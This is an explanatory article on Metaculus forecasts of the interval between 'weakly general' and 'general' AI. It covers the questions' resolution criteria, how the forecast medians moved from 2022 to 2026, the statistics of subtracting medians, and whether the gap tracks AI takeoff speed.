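# The Metaculus question on the time between weakly general AI and general AI

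## What the question asks and how it would resolve

Metaculus is an online platform where users forecast developments in science, politics and technology. Two of its most cited questions are when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will. A third, the gap question, is how much time will pass between the two. Some people treat that interval as a clue to takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

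Metaculus defines weakly general AI as a single system that passes four specified tests, and general AI as a single system that passes four other tests, most of them harder. Its questions about when each will arrive were both still open when it listed them in 2026, some time after mid-May. The median forecasts were then 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI.

Searches of Metaculus did not find the gap question's page, so its title, author, opening date, unit, range, number of forecasters and current forecast are unconfirmed, as are its provisions for an annulled parent question or a reversed order. Two similar questions are easy to mistake for it but have different endpoints. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about the wait for the first superintelligent AI, and *After a weak AGI is created, how many months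 will it be* (Barnett) asks about the wait for a superintelligent "oracle". The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* mistook casens's question for the gap question.

### How a date question works

Metaculus forecasters spread probability over a range of dates, and the site combines their forecasts into one aggregate, the community prediction. Its headline figure is the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, according to the combined forecast. The site also shows the quartiles, which mark off the middle 50% of the probability. At one point, for example, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,663 forecasters and a median of 2 May 2027. The middle half ran from 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030, and 1.5% of the probability lay beyond 2200.

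The Lifeboat Foundation notes that Metaculus users earn scores for accuracy, which gives them a reason to come back and update their forecasts. A user called Anthony opened the weakly general AI question on 18 January 2020, and it closes on 1 January 2200, so users may have to wait a while for their scores.

A question's published criteria determine how it resolves, and they can differ from what its title suggests. If a company released a system that everyone called general AI but that failed one of the listed tests, the question would stay open. A careful forecaster therefore predicts both when a system will meet the criteria and when the people who resolve the question will accept that it has.

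### The two lists of criteria

The weakly general AI question began as an attempt to narrow a wide spread of expert opinion. Its background text, which survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. One problem with such surveys is that respondents may have different machines in mind, so the question lists concrete tests to give everyone the same target. Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* takes the same approach with more demanding tests.

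| | Weakly general AI (question 3479) | General AI (question 5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated human, easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% mean accuracy on the Hendrycks question set |
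| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level APPS coding problems, first attempt |
| Action | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembly of a complex model car |

In a Turing test, human judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine. The Loebner Prize, a now-defunct annual chatbot contest, reserved its silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. The general AI version is much tougher. It lasts two hours, participants can send each other pictures and sound files, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to try to unmask the machine. A single success is enough, provided that Metaculus' administrators think the test well designed. Oddly, the criteria for weakly general AI require a system to pass "reliably", without specifying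 a pass rate.

A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that can only be interpreted using common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. The rules mention Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences, and accept any comparable set on which people score at least 90%. The Hendrycks set, better known as MMLU, tests academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics.

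A weakly general system must match a 75th-percentile student on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the exam pages. In 2016, that meant a score of 600. The general AI list has programming in place of school mathematics. The system must solve 90% of the job-interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of coding problems at several levels of difficulty. The rules count "top-1 strict accuracy", which means that the system gets one attempt at each problem, so a developer cannot generate many programs and submit the best, and that the program must pass every test case.

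*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from the 1980s, notorious among AI researchers because a player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any points. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The last requirement for general AI is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without human help, given suitable actuators (such as robot arms) and instructions written for people. One demonstration is enough here too.

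Both questions require a "single unified software system", so a laboratory cannot collect the four results from four separate programs. The weakly general AI text, as Our World in Data reproduces it, gives examples of unity: the system can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or identify objects on the screen while it plays the Atari game. The requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised parts, but it is unclear whether it excludes a language model that hands the game to a separate game-playing program and reports on its progress. That system could talk about the game, as the rule requires, although a specialist component would have played it. One trader bet "no" in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, citing the unity requirement and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

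### Who rules, and which date counts

The weakly general AI question can resolve when someone demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria, or when the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them. The second route matters because few companies have a commercial reason to test a new model on a forty-year-old video game. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

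The general AI question can resolve by the same two routes or by a third, a vote by a committee of the question's author and two chosen experts. Whichever comes first counts, so the committee can resolve the question without waiting for a demonstration or a company's statement. In the weakly general AI question, the vote is for settling a dispute.

Both questions resolve to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities, even if engineers finished the system earlier or a committee rules on it later.

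Because of this backdating, a forecaster can coherently assign some probability to past dates while the question is still open. They only need to expect that judges will later accept a system that a company has already announced.

The dating rule is ambiguous when someone demonstrates a system's capabilities only after its release. If a company released a model in March and an outside team showed in December that the same model could clear *Montezuma's Revenge*, the wording would allow either month as the date on which the public learned of the system "and its capabilities". The choice would move the resolution by nine months.

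### Edits to the criteria

Both questions have changed since they opened. The weakly general AI question used to be named as a question about artificial general intelligence. The web address of one Metaculus copy still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system", and an early version of the text defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the same four tests that now define weakly general AI. Old commentary on "the Metaculus AGI forecast" may therefore refer to either question.

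The general AI question once had a stricter knowledge test, which required a system to score at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects in the Hendrycks set, as well as 90% on average. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, quoted the 75% requirement on 4 February 2025. It is missing from the text that Metaculus displayed on 26 February 2026 and from another copy dated 15 March 2026, so it was removed in the year or so after Ånestrand wrote.

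The older text for weakly general AI allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, though other mathematics problems were allowed if they were arguably distinct from the SAT. A copy from March 2023 still has this limit, but copies from early 2026 do not. The condition was awkward because a developer who trains a model on a large share of the public internet can hardly certify how many old exam papers the data included.

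Removing a condition from general AI can only make its date earlier or leave it unchanged, so that edit tends to shorten the gap. Removing one from weakly general AI tends to lengthen it. Either edit may well have no effect, because a question resolves only when one system has met every condition on its list, and dropping a condition changes the date only if that condition was delaying resolution.

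### Subtracting one date from the other

The interval is *G* − *W*, where *W* is the resolution date of weakly general AI and *G* is that of general AI. It could be negative, because the criteria do not guarantee that every general AI system also counts as weakly general.

In practice, a system that meets the general AI criteria should also meet most of the weakly general ones. A system that survives two hours of hostile questioning should easily pass a Loebner-type test and handle Winograd schemas. One that scores 90% on the Hendrycks set, which includes high-school and college mathematics, should manage the SAT. The Atari game is the exception, since nothing on the general AI list resembles it. If a company announced a system in June 2029 that met all four general AI criteria, but no system learned *Montezuma's Revenge* within the allotted 100 hours until September, general AI would have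 arrived first and the interval would be minus three months. The old limit on SAT papers could also have made the interval negative, because it concerned a system's training history, and a very able system could have broken it.

The gap could be zero if the game is the last of the lower tests to be passed, because the first system to pass it may also be able to build the model car and meet the other general AI criteria. A single press release would then resolve both questions on the same day. Other systems might have passed three of the four lower tests in the preceding years, but the interval would not reflect that progress.

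Secrecy also affects the result, because both dates depend on public disclosure. Call the delay between building a system and describing it in public *d*, with one value for each question. Then:

recorded interval = time between the two systems' completion + (*d* for general AI − *d* for weakly general AI)

Delays in announcing the two systems change the recorded interval unless the delays are equal. If a company finishes a weakly general system in January 2028 but doesn't announce it until July, and another company finishes and announces a general one in January 2030, the recorded interval is 18 months, although the systems were finished 24 months apart. A delay in announcing only the second system would lengthen the recorded interval instead.

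The judges' rulings can also change the measured gap. A late ruling doesn't change it, because the resolution date is backdated, but a strict one can. For example, the judges of the weakly general AI question might reject a system from March 2027 as a bundle of specialised parts and accept a rival from March 2028. With general AI's date unchanged, the gap would then be a year shorter than if they had accepted the first system. Each question has its own panel, so one may be stricter than the other.

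The interval can't be calculated if either event never happens or if Metaculus annuls either question, because one of the two dates would be missing. The community prediction for weakly general AI has put a percent or two of its probability beyond 2200, past the end of the question's scale, and no one could score the gap in those cases.

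## How the forecast gap moved, and two ways to calculate it

There are two ways to estimate the interval from Metaculus forecasts. The simpler one, the difference of medians, is the median date for general AI minus the median date for weakly general AI. The other, the median gap, is the median of people's forecasts of the interval itself. The two figures can be years apart even if every forecaster is consistent. Only the difference of medians has a known history, because neither the gap question's past forecasts nor its wording has been confirmed.

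### The difference of medians since 2022

Metaculus opened the general AI question on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weakly general one, so no gap can be calculated before then. The forecast for weakly general AI was unsteady from the start. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts it at 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had answered. A newsletter post, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), reported 2036, with the middle half of the probability between 2029 and 2059. About a year later, the median had moved later again, to 2042.

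The 2042 figure comes from Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an undated entry in the site's AI Progress Essay Contest. The essay gave 2057 for general AI and seems to date from about the first half of 2022. It cites two questions on the wait for superintelligence, apparently Barnett's and casens's, and casens's opened only on 30 December 2021. In 2023, The Decoder also reported almost the same medians, October 2042 and mid-2057, for about a year earlier.

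Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for 31 October 2022, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives those for 24 March 2023. The Decoder's article was published no later than 18 July 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it. Most of the later figures come from stored copies of Metaculus' pages.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference in months | Source |
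|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2042 | 2057 | about 180 | Metaculus contest essay |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 144 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over 2 years away | about 10 years away | about 96 | Leong |
| By 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 69 | The Decoder |
| Undated | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* |
| Winter 2024–25 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | about 40 | Anthony; Metaculus |
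| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 | Metaculus |
| By July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | Metaculus |

The first three differences are rough because the sources give only whole years. The winter difference is also rough because it combines a December 2024 copy of one question with a February 2025 copy of the other. In mid-November 2024, the pages for casens's and Barnett's questions listed weakly general AI at 2 October and 19 September 2027, and using either date would reduce the difference to about 30 months. The undated row's place in the order is a guess. The figures in the last row appear in copies stored under both July and October 2026, so they date from July at the latest and may well have changed since.

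At first both forecast dates moved earlier, and the date for general AI moved more. Between early 2022 and October 2022, the median for weakly general AI moved 14 years earlier and the median for general AI moved 17. By March 2023, the weakly general median had moved roughly another three years earlier and the general one roughly another seven. The Decoder attributed the changes to recent progress in AI, especially in language models.

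After that, the two forecast dates stopped moving together. From mid-2023 to the winter of 2024–25, the date for weakly general AI moved 11 months later, while the date for general AI moved 18 months earlier. Both then moved later, general AI by more than three years and weakly general AI by ten months. By October 2025, the gap between them was almost the same as in 2023. Over the next eight months, weakly general AI moved eight months later and general AI moved four months earlier. By July 2026, both had moved earlier, weakly general AI by about nine months and general AI by 27.

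The gap fell from 69 months in 2023 to 38 in 2026, mostly because the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later. The date for general AI moved only 11 months earlier. The narrowing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expect faster progress between the two milestones. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026. When that month passed with the question still open, forecasters had to move their probability to later dates. Each such delay shrinks the gap unless they also push general AI back.

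The number of forecasters on the weakly general question also grew, from 747 when The Decoder wrote about it to about 1,800 by July 2026. Some of the movement may therefore come from new forecasters rather than from earlier ones changing their minds.

It is also unclear how much skill these movements reflect. In a comment on Leong's post, Vasco Grilo listed Metaculus' Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so lower is better. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.145 across all subjects but 0.254 on AI, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. This is weak evidence, because the sample included only 13 AI questions and forecasting a date is a different task.

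### An apparent contradiction

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared its 57-month gap with the superintelligence question's forecast of 25.82 months. Both intervals start from weak AGI. Superintelligence should be harder to reach than general AI, yet the forecast wait for it was less than half as long.

Others had already noticed the problem. The contest essay, written when the difference of medians was 15 years, found median waits for superintelligence of 13.5 and 7.15 months on two questions that defined it as being better than humans at basically all tasks. The essay compared these forecasts to expecting a human on Mars before one in the stratosphere. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, someone asked how general AI could come 11 years after weakly general AI if superintelligence was due about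 10 months after the first AGI. The reply was that people had already pointed this out at least twice and forecasters still hadn't corrected the forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Difference of medians | Weak AGI to superintelligent AI (casens) | Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle (Barnett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated post | 57 months | 25.8 months | – |
| November 2024 | roughly 30 to 40 months | 42.2 months | 19.7 months |
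| Late October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months | 22.4 months |
| By July 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months | – |

The mismatch is much smaller than it was in 2022, but in Metaculus' 2026 figures superintelligence is still forecast to follow weak AGI sooner than general AI does. The winter of 2024–25 was an exception for casens's question, though the dates compared there don't match exactly. Between early 2022 and November 2024, the difference of medians fell from 15 years to about three, while the forecast wait for superintelligence rose from at most 13.5 months to 42.2 months.

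One commenter on the post suggested that Metaculus has too few users, with too little motivation, to correct such mismatches. That is plausible, since a Metaculus user who spots a mismatch can only adjust their own forecasts, while a trader on a betting market who spotted two incompatible prices could profit by betting against both.

Another suggested that different people answer each question, and the forecaster counts support this. By July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI and 357 had forecast the wait for superintelligence, so at least four in five of the first group had never answered the second question.

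Who is forecasting can also matter more than which question they answer. Hadshar's figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT, which asked about an "advanced AI" with criteria between Metaculus' two sets. Metaculus' medians at the time were 2028 and 2040, so forecasters with the same views should have given a date between them. The tournament's experts said 2046, and its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, said 2060.

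Forecasts also go stale because people forget to update them. Barnett's question had 231 forecasters in November 2024 and only nine more by late October 2025. Its median rose from 19.7 to 22.4 months over that period, while the median for casens's very similar question fell by more than nine months. These opposite movements would be hard to explain if the same people were answering both questions and keeping their forecasts up to date.

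### Why medians do not subtract

The last explanation on the post is mathematical, and it would hold even if the same people answered all three questions and kept their answers consistent. The median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians. Suppose there are three equally likely cases:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | year 1 | year 2 | 1 year |
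| Case B | year 2 | year 10 | 8 years |
| Case C | year 10 | year 11 | 1 year |
| Median | year 2 | year 10 | 1 year |

The difference of medians is eight years, but the wait is only one year in two of the three cases. Both median dates come from case B, which has an unusually long gap, so subtracting them ignores the other two cases.

The difference of medians can also understate the median gap. If weakly general AI arrived in year 1, 5 or 6 and general AI in year 6, 6 or 11 respectively, the difference of medians would be one year and the median gap would be five years.

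Subtracting the earlier average date from the later one does give the average gap. In the table, the average dates are 4⅓ and 7⅔ years, and the average gap is 3⅓ years. But the small share of probability beyond 2200 has no specific date to include in an average.

The 2026 quartiles of Metaculus' two date forecasts constrain the median gap only loosely. They give a 75% chance that weakly general AI comes after 23 September 2026, and a 75% chance that general AI comes by October 2036. Each statement has a 25% chance of being false, so there is at least a 50% chance that both are true and the gap is at most about ten years. The same reasoning with the other two quartiles gives a lower limit of minus 19 months. The published quartiles are therefore consistent with any median gap from minus 19 months to about ten years, including the 38 months from subtraction.

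Medians do preserve order, though, which gives a tighter limit. If superintelligence never precedes general AI, the wait for superintelligence is always at least as long as the gap, so its median must be too. A consistent crowd that forecasts 28.1 months to superintelligence should therefore forecast no more than 28.1 months on the gap question. That limit is about ten months below the result of subtraction. The assumption could fail, since a superintelligent program might exist before anyone has shown it assembling a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

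Even experienced forecasters sometimes get the order wrong. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters gave a median 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. They gave "transformative AI", which the survey defined as exactly that growth, a 3.8% chance by 2070, even though an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100.

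### A test for contradictions

The post and its commenters did not check whether the Metaculus forecasts contradict each other in this strict sense, but a short calculation can. Let *a* be a date and *b* a length of time. If weakly general AI arrives by *a* and superintelligence follows within *b*, then superintelligence exists by *a* + *b*. So does general AI, assuming again that superintelligence never comes first. The probability of general AI by that date must be at least the probability that both conditions hold, which gives:

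P(general AI by *a* + *b*) ≥ P(weakly general AI by *a*) + P(superintelligence gap ≤ *b*) − 1

The 2026 upper quartiles are 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI and 117 months for the superintelligence gap. Each marks a 75% probability, so the right-hand side is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the forecast for general AI must give at least a 50% chance by August 2039. It meets this requirement, reaching 50% in November 2030 and 75% in October 2036. The October 2025 forecasts also pass, since they required a 50% chance by August 2042 and the median for general AI was June 2033.

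The test is lenient because it allows for the smallest possible overlap between the two conditions. If the arrival date and the length of the wait were independent, the 2026 quartiles would require a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, by August 2039, and the forecast would still pass.

With medians, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so any forecast passes the test. The 57 and 25.82 months in the post therefore don't prove a contradiction. The 2022 medians don't either, although Metaculus called them "a clear contradiction" in its contest essay. Proving one would take more of the distribution than the medians. For example, if the upper quartiles in 2022 had been 2050 for weakly general AI and five years for the wait for superintelligence, general AI would have needed at least a 50% chance by 2055, and a median of 2057 would have failed the test.

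## Whether the gap measures takeoff speed

If AI improves explosively once it nears human level, a system that passes the easier tests should soon lead to one that passes the harder ones, so a long wait would suggest slower progress. The contest essay on Metaculus made this argument when the difference between the medians was 15 years. It called the gap "soft evidence for slower takeoffs" because its author expected AI to pass the harder tests much sooner than that in a fast takeoff.

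The essay counted a takeoff as fast if less than two years separated AGI from superintelligence, a threshold its author admitted was somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, the two direct forecasts of the wait for superintelligence, both well under two years, suggested a fast takeoff, while the 15-year gap suggested a slow one. The forecasts have since moved closer together. By July 2026, the difference of medians was over two years, and the median on casens's question was just over two years.

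The author also looked at what Metaculus users expected in the economy and in science:

| Event | Median forecast in the essay |
|---|---|
| World economic growth averages over 6% for ten years | 2081 |
| World output is 30% above that of any earlier year | 2098 |
| World economic growth averages over 10% for ten years | 2131 |
| An AI wins a Nobel prize | 2192 |
| Large-scale automation | 2224 |

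General AI was forecast for 2057, so these dates implied that its effects would take decades to appear. But the author suspected that some respondents had not thought about AI at all. That seems right, because few people who expected general AI in 2057 can also have expected large-scale automation to take another 167 years.

On another question, which did mention AI, forecasters gave a 70% chance that world output would grow by more than 30% in at least one of the 15 years after transformative AI. The essay found this inconclusive, since the jump could come in the first year or the fifteenth, and growth of 20% a year would not count. It also argued that progress in deep learning had been fairly regular, with somewhat predictable gains from more data, bigger models and more computing power. It concluded that most of the forecasts were mild evidence against a fast takeoff, but that small changes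 in wording produced very different answers.

The gap also has a practical advantage over other measures of takeoff, because it runs between two events with published criteria, and anyone will be able to look up the dates if both happen. As the essay pointed out, some people define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, so using growth to measure what happens afterwards would be circular. Another measure, a Nobel-worthy discovery, might need only a narrow system. Forecasts of the time to superintelligence depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined.

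How much a long gap should change someone's mind depends on how often it would occur in each kind of takeoff. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and expects a gap of over three years in 20% of fast takeoffs and 60% of slow ones. Seeing such a gap should lower their probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 25%. But if robotics or a lack of interested testers would cause a long gap in half of fast takeoffs, the probability should fall only to about 45%.

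### Do the two lists measure the same ability?

The last test to fall on each list sets that question's date, so roughly:

gap = date of the last general AI test − date of the last weakly general AI test

Suppose AI passes the six language, mathematics and coding tests by 2027, *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2028 and the model car test in 2031. The gap is three years, which is the time between passing the video game test and passing the robotics test. It would still be three years if AI had passed the other six tests in 2020.

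That may well happen, because the written tests are probably no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 88.7% on the Hendrycks set, just short of the required 90%, and newer models are much stronger.

Coding has advanced quickly too. GPT-4 scored 22% on APPS and 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project cite an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. They think the staff probably overestimate the speedup, but a model anywhere near that useful should handle interview problems. Errors in the APPS problems could still keep scores below 90%. Developers also lose interest in old benchmarks, and in early 2025 most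 of the best models had no published score on either APPS or the Hendrycks set.

The adversarial Turing test is harder to judge, because a chatbot can fail it for reasons that have little to do with ability. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a mainstream chatbot will refuse with a short lecture that reveals it is an AI. A company could perhaps train a model to behave more like a person, but the question can't resolve until someone does. Someone also has to build a general-purpose model that learns *Montezuma's Revenge* within the allotted hours.

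The model car test looks like the most serious technical obstacle. Robotics lagged well behind coding in early 2025, and this may well be the last general AI test that AI passes. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot arm would transform the economy while the general AI question stayed open.

But a fast takeoff should also speed up robotics. The question requires only one assembled car, and the robot arms can be existing ones, so no new factories are needed. The robots mostly need better control software, which very capable AI researchers should be able to write. Eli Lifland of AI Futures expects hardware research and production to take longer to speed up than software, but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. A fast takeoff could therefore leave the car unbuilt for a year or two, but probably not for ten. This makes the 15-year gap forecast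 in 2022 better evidence of a slow takeoff than the 38-month gap forecast in 2026.

The general AI list could also be too easy. All its tasks are fairly short, so a system might pass every test and still be unable to run a project lasting several weeks. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether it will seem absurd to call the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. Its creator would roughly judge this by whether a fundamental limitation would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines, even with more computing power. Traders in this small play-money market put the chance of a "yes" at 76%.

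### Does the interval cover the takeoff?

The essay defined takeoff as the period from AGI to superintelligence, while the gap ends at general AI. The gap could therefore cover a different period from takeoff, even if both lists measured ability perfectly.

Takeoff could be over before the gap ends. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good at research that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give it up, would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If Metaculus' July medians were right too, most of the takeoff could happen within months of the arrival of weakly general AI, and the gap would then continue until a robot could build a car.

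Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) is less confident and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he expects such a system to lead quickly to much broader abilities because it could help build its successors.

Alternatively, both milestones could come before takeoff starts. If AI passes all eight tests by 2030 but cannot do research on its own until 2040, the gap will measure the last stage of human-led progress.

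Someone who expects smooth progress might reply that the speed of AI before takeoff is a good guide to its speed during takeoff. The trouble is that a fast takeoff usually depends on acceleration, with each doubling of AI's contribution to research taking less time than the one before. Let the first doubling take 12 months, and let each later one take *b* times as long as the last. Then:

time for *n* doublings = 12 × (1 − *bⁿ*) / (1 − *b*) months

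| | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.7 | 20 months | 39 months |
| *b* = 1.2 | 26 months | 26 years |

After two doublings the fast case is six months ahead, but after ten it is more than two decades ahead. Forecasters who agree completely about the next two years can therefore still disagree about takeoff, and a gap that ends early would not show which of them is right. The AI Futures Project has used both values of *b*. Its *AI 2027* forecast had a *b* of about 0.7. In the model it published in December 2025, the median *b* was 1.2 if better research judgement were the only source of progress, though *b* was below 1 in 38% of simulations.

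### Do announcement dates track ability?

The two resolution dates also depend on what companies make public, but the early stages of a takeoff could happen inside a company. Lifland and colleagues based much of their November forecast on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Neither Metaculus question measures research speed, so progress could accelerate a great deal before it affected either date.

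Neither backdating nor a committee vote can correct the date if a company has said nothing about its system. Such secrecy matters more when the gap is short. Keeping a general AI system secret for six months would lengthen a one-year gap by half but would hardly change a 15-year gap.

### How much weight do the forecasters deserve?

Lifland gives little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI, although he was once tenth on the site's leaderboard. His main reason is that the site rewards quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. He also objected that Metaculus lets anyone forecast, instead of choosing a small group with strong records.

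The second objection looks weaker given figures that Lifland himself gave. Metaculus also had a forecast that gave more weight to users with better records, and it barely beat the ordinary community prediction. On yes-or-no questions at the time of resolution, it scored 0.438 against 0.426, where higher is better. These scores cover all subjects, however, so a group chosen for its knowledge of AI might still do better. A professional-level forecaster who replied to Lifland thought Metaculus benefited from a more diverse crowd and a more sophisticated way of combining forecasts than Lifland's forecasting group had, but considered effort more important than either.

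It is also unclear what people are forecasting. Some may read the criteria closely and consider tasks such as assembling a model car, while others may give a date for whatever they call AGI. People who ignore the details would make the gap a worse forecast of the interval that Metaculus will eventually record, but they might make it a better guide to beliefs about takeoff, because robotics and Atari games would not affect their answers.

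Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year. Some experts Alexander consulted doubted that there was a real problem with AI forecasts.

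If forecasters put both Metaculus dates too late by the same number of months, the gap between them is still correct. But if AI progresses faster than they expect, the forecast gap is too long as well. In July 2026, the medians for weakly general and general AI were about 14 and 52 months away. If both arrived in half that time, the gap would be 19 months instead of 38, which would change it from slow to fast by the essay's two-year standard.

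Specialists make the same mistake. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast.

### Two measures built for the purpose

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. In his model, as AI takes over more tasks, research on software and chips speeds up, which makes it possible to train better AI that can take over still more tasks. The model also allows for physical delays, such as the roughly one year between designing a chip and selling it. In a run of the model with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI Futures author, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and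 runaway progress began in mid-2028.

This measure covers a much wider range of work than eight tests, and slow progress in robotics alone cannot delay it, but nobody can say exactly when it starts. Early readers of Davidson's work disagreed about whether the chatbots of the time could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The answer depends on how one divides work into tasks, and on whether looking up a recipe counts as much as proving a theorem.

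The AI Futures Project measures the time between two later milestones, an "automated coder" and superintelligence. The first is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project's model defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. This interval covers the period that the essay called takeoff, which the Metaculus gap may miss.

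At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, in which takeoff happens over the course of 2027. At that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months, although they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and then to between 70% and 90%.

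The August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the model's takeoff somewhat slower by including the time it takes to retrain an AI after improving its software, which the model had previously left out. The model still leaves out the automation of chip research and production. Halstead thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He also gave a 25% chance that getting from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts would take at least six months, even if the model's estimate was shorter, to allow for other bottlenecks the model might miss.

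The November update moved the dates earlier again. It also cited a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

These forecasts are no steadier than those on Metaculus. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder in their model, so the November forecast of such a researcher in 2027 implies that Lifland's date for the coder moved about two years earlier in three months.

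Researchers can vary a model's inputs to estimate how a policy would affect AI progress, which they can't do with a single forecast interval like the Metaculus gap. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures model to test a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. In the AI Futures model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays weren't longer because research continued with the previous frontier model, which was only slightly worse.

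The AI Futures model's answers depend on estimates, such as how fast AI's research judgement improves, and no outside panel will rule on when an automated coder has arrived. Metaculus has published rules for resolving the question, and far more people forecast its dates. Its forecasts also include the chance that governments or companies slow AI down, while the AI Futures model assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments paused AI development for two years after weakly general AI arrived, the Metaculus gap could grow by two years, even if the technology was capable of a very fast takeoff.
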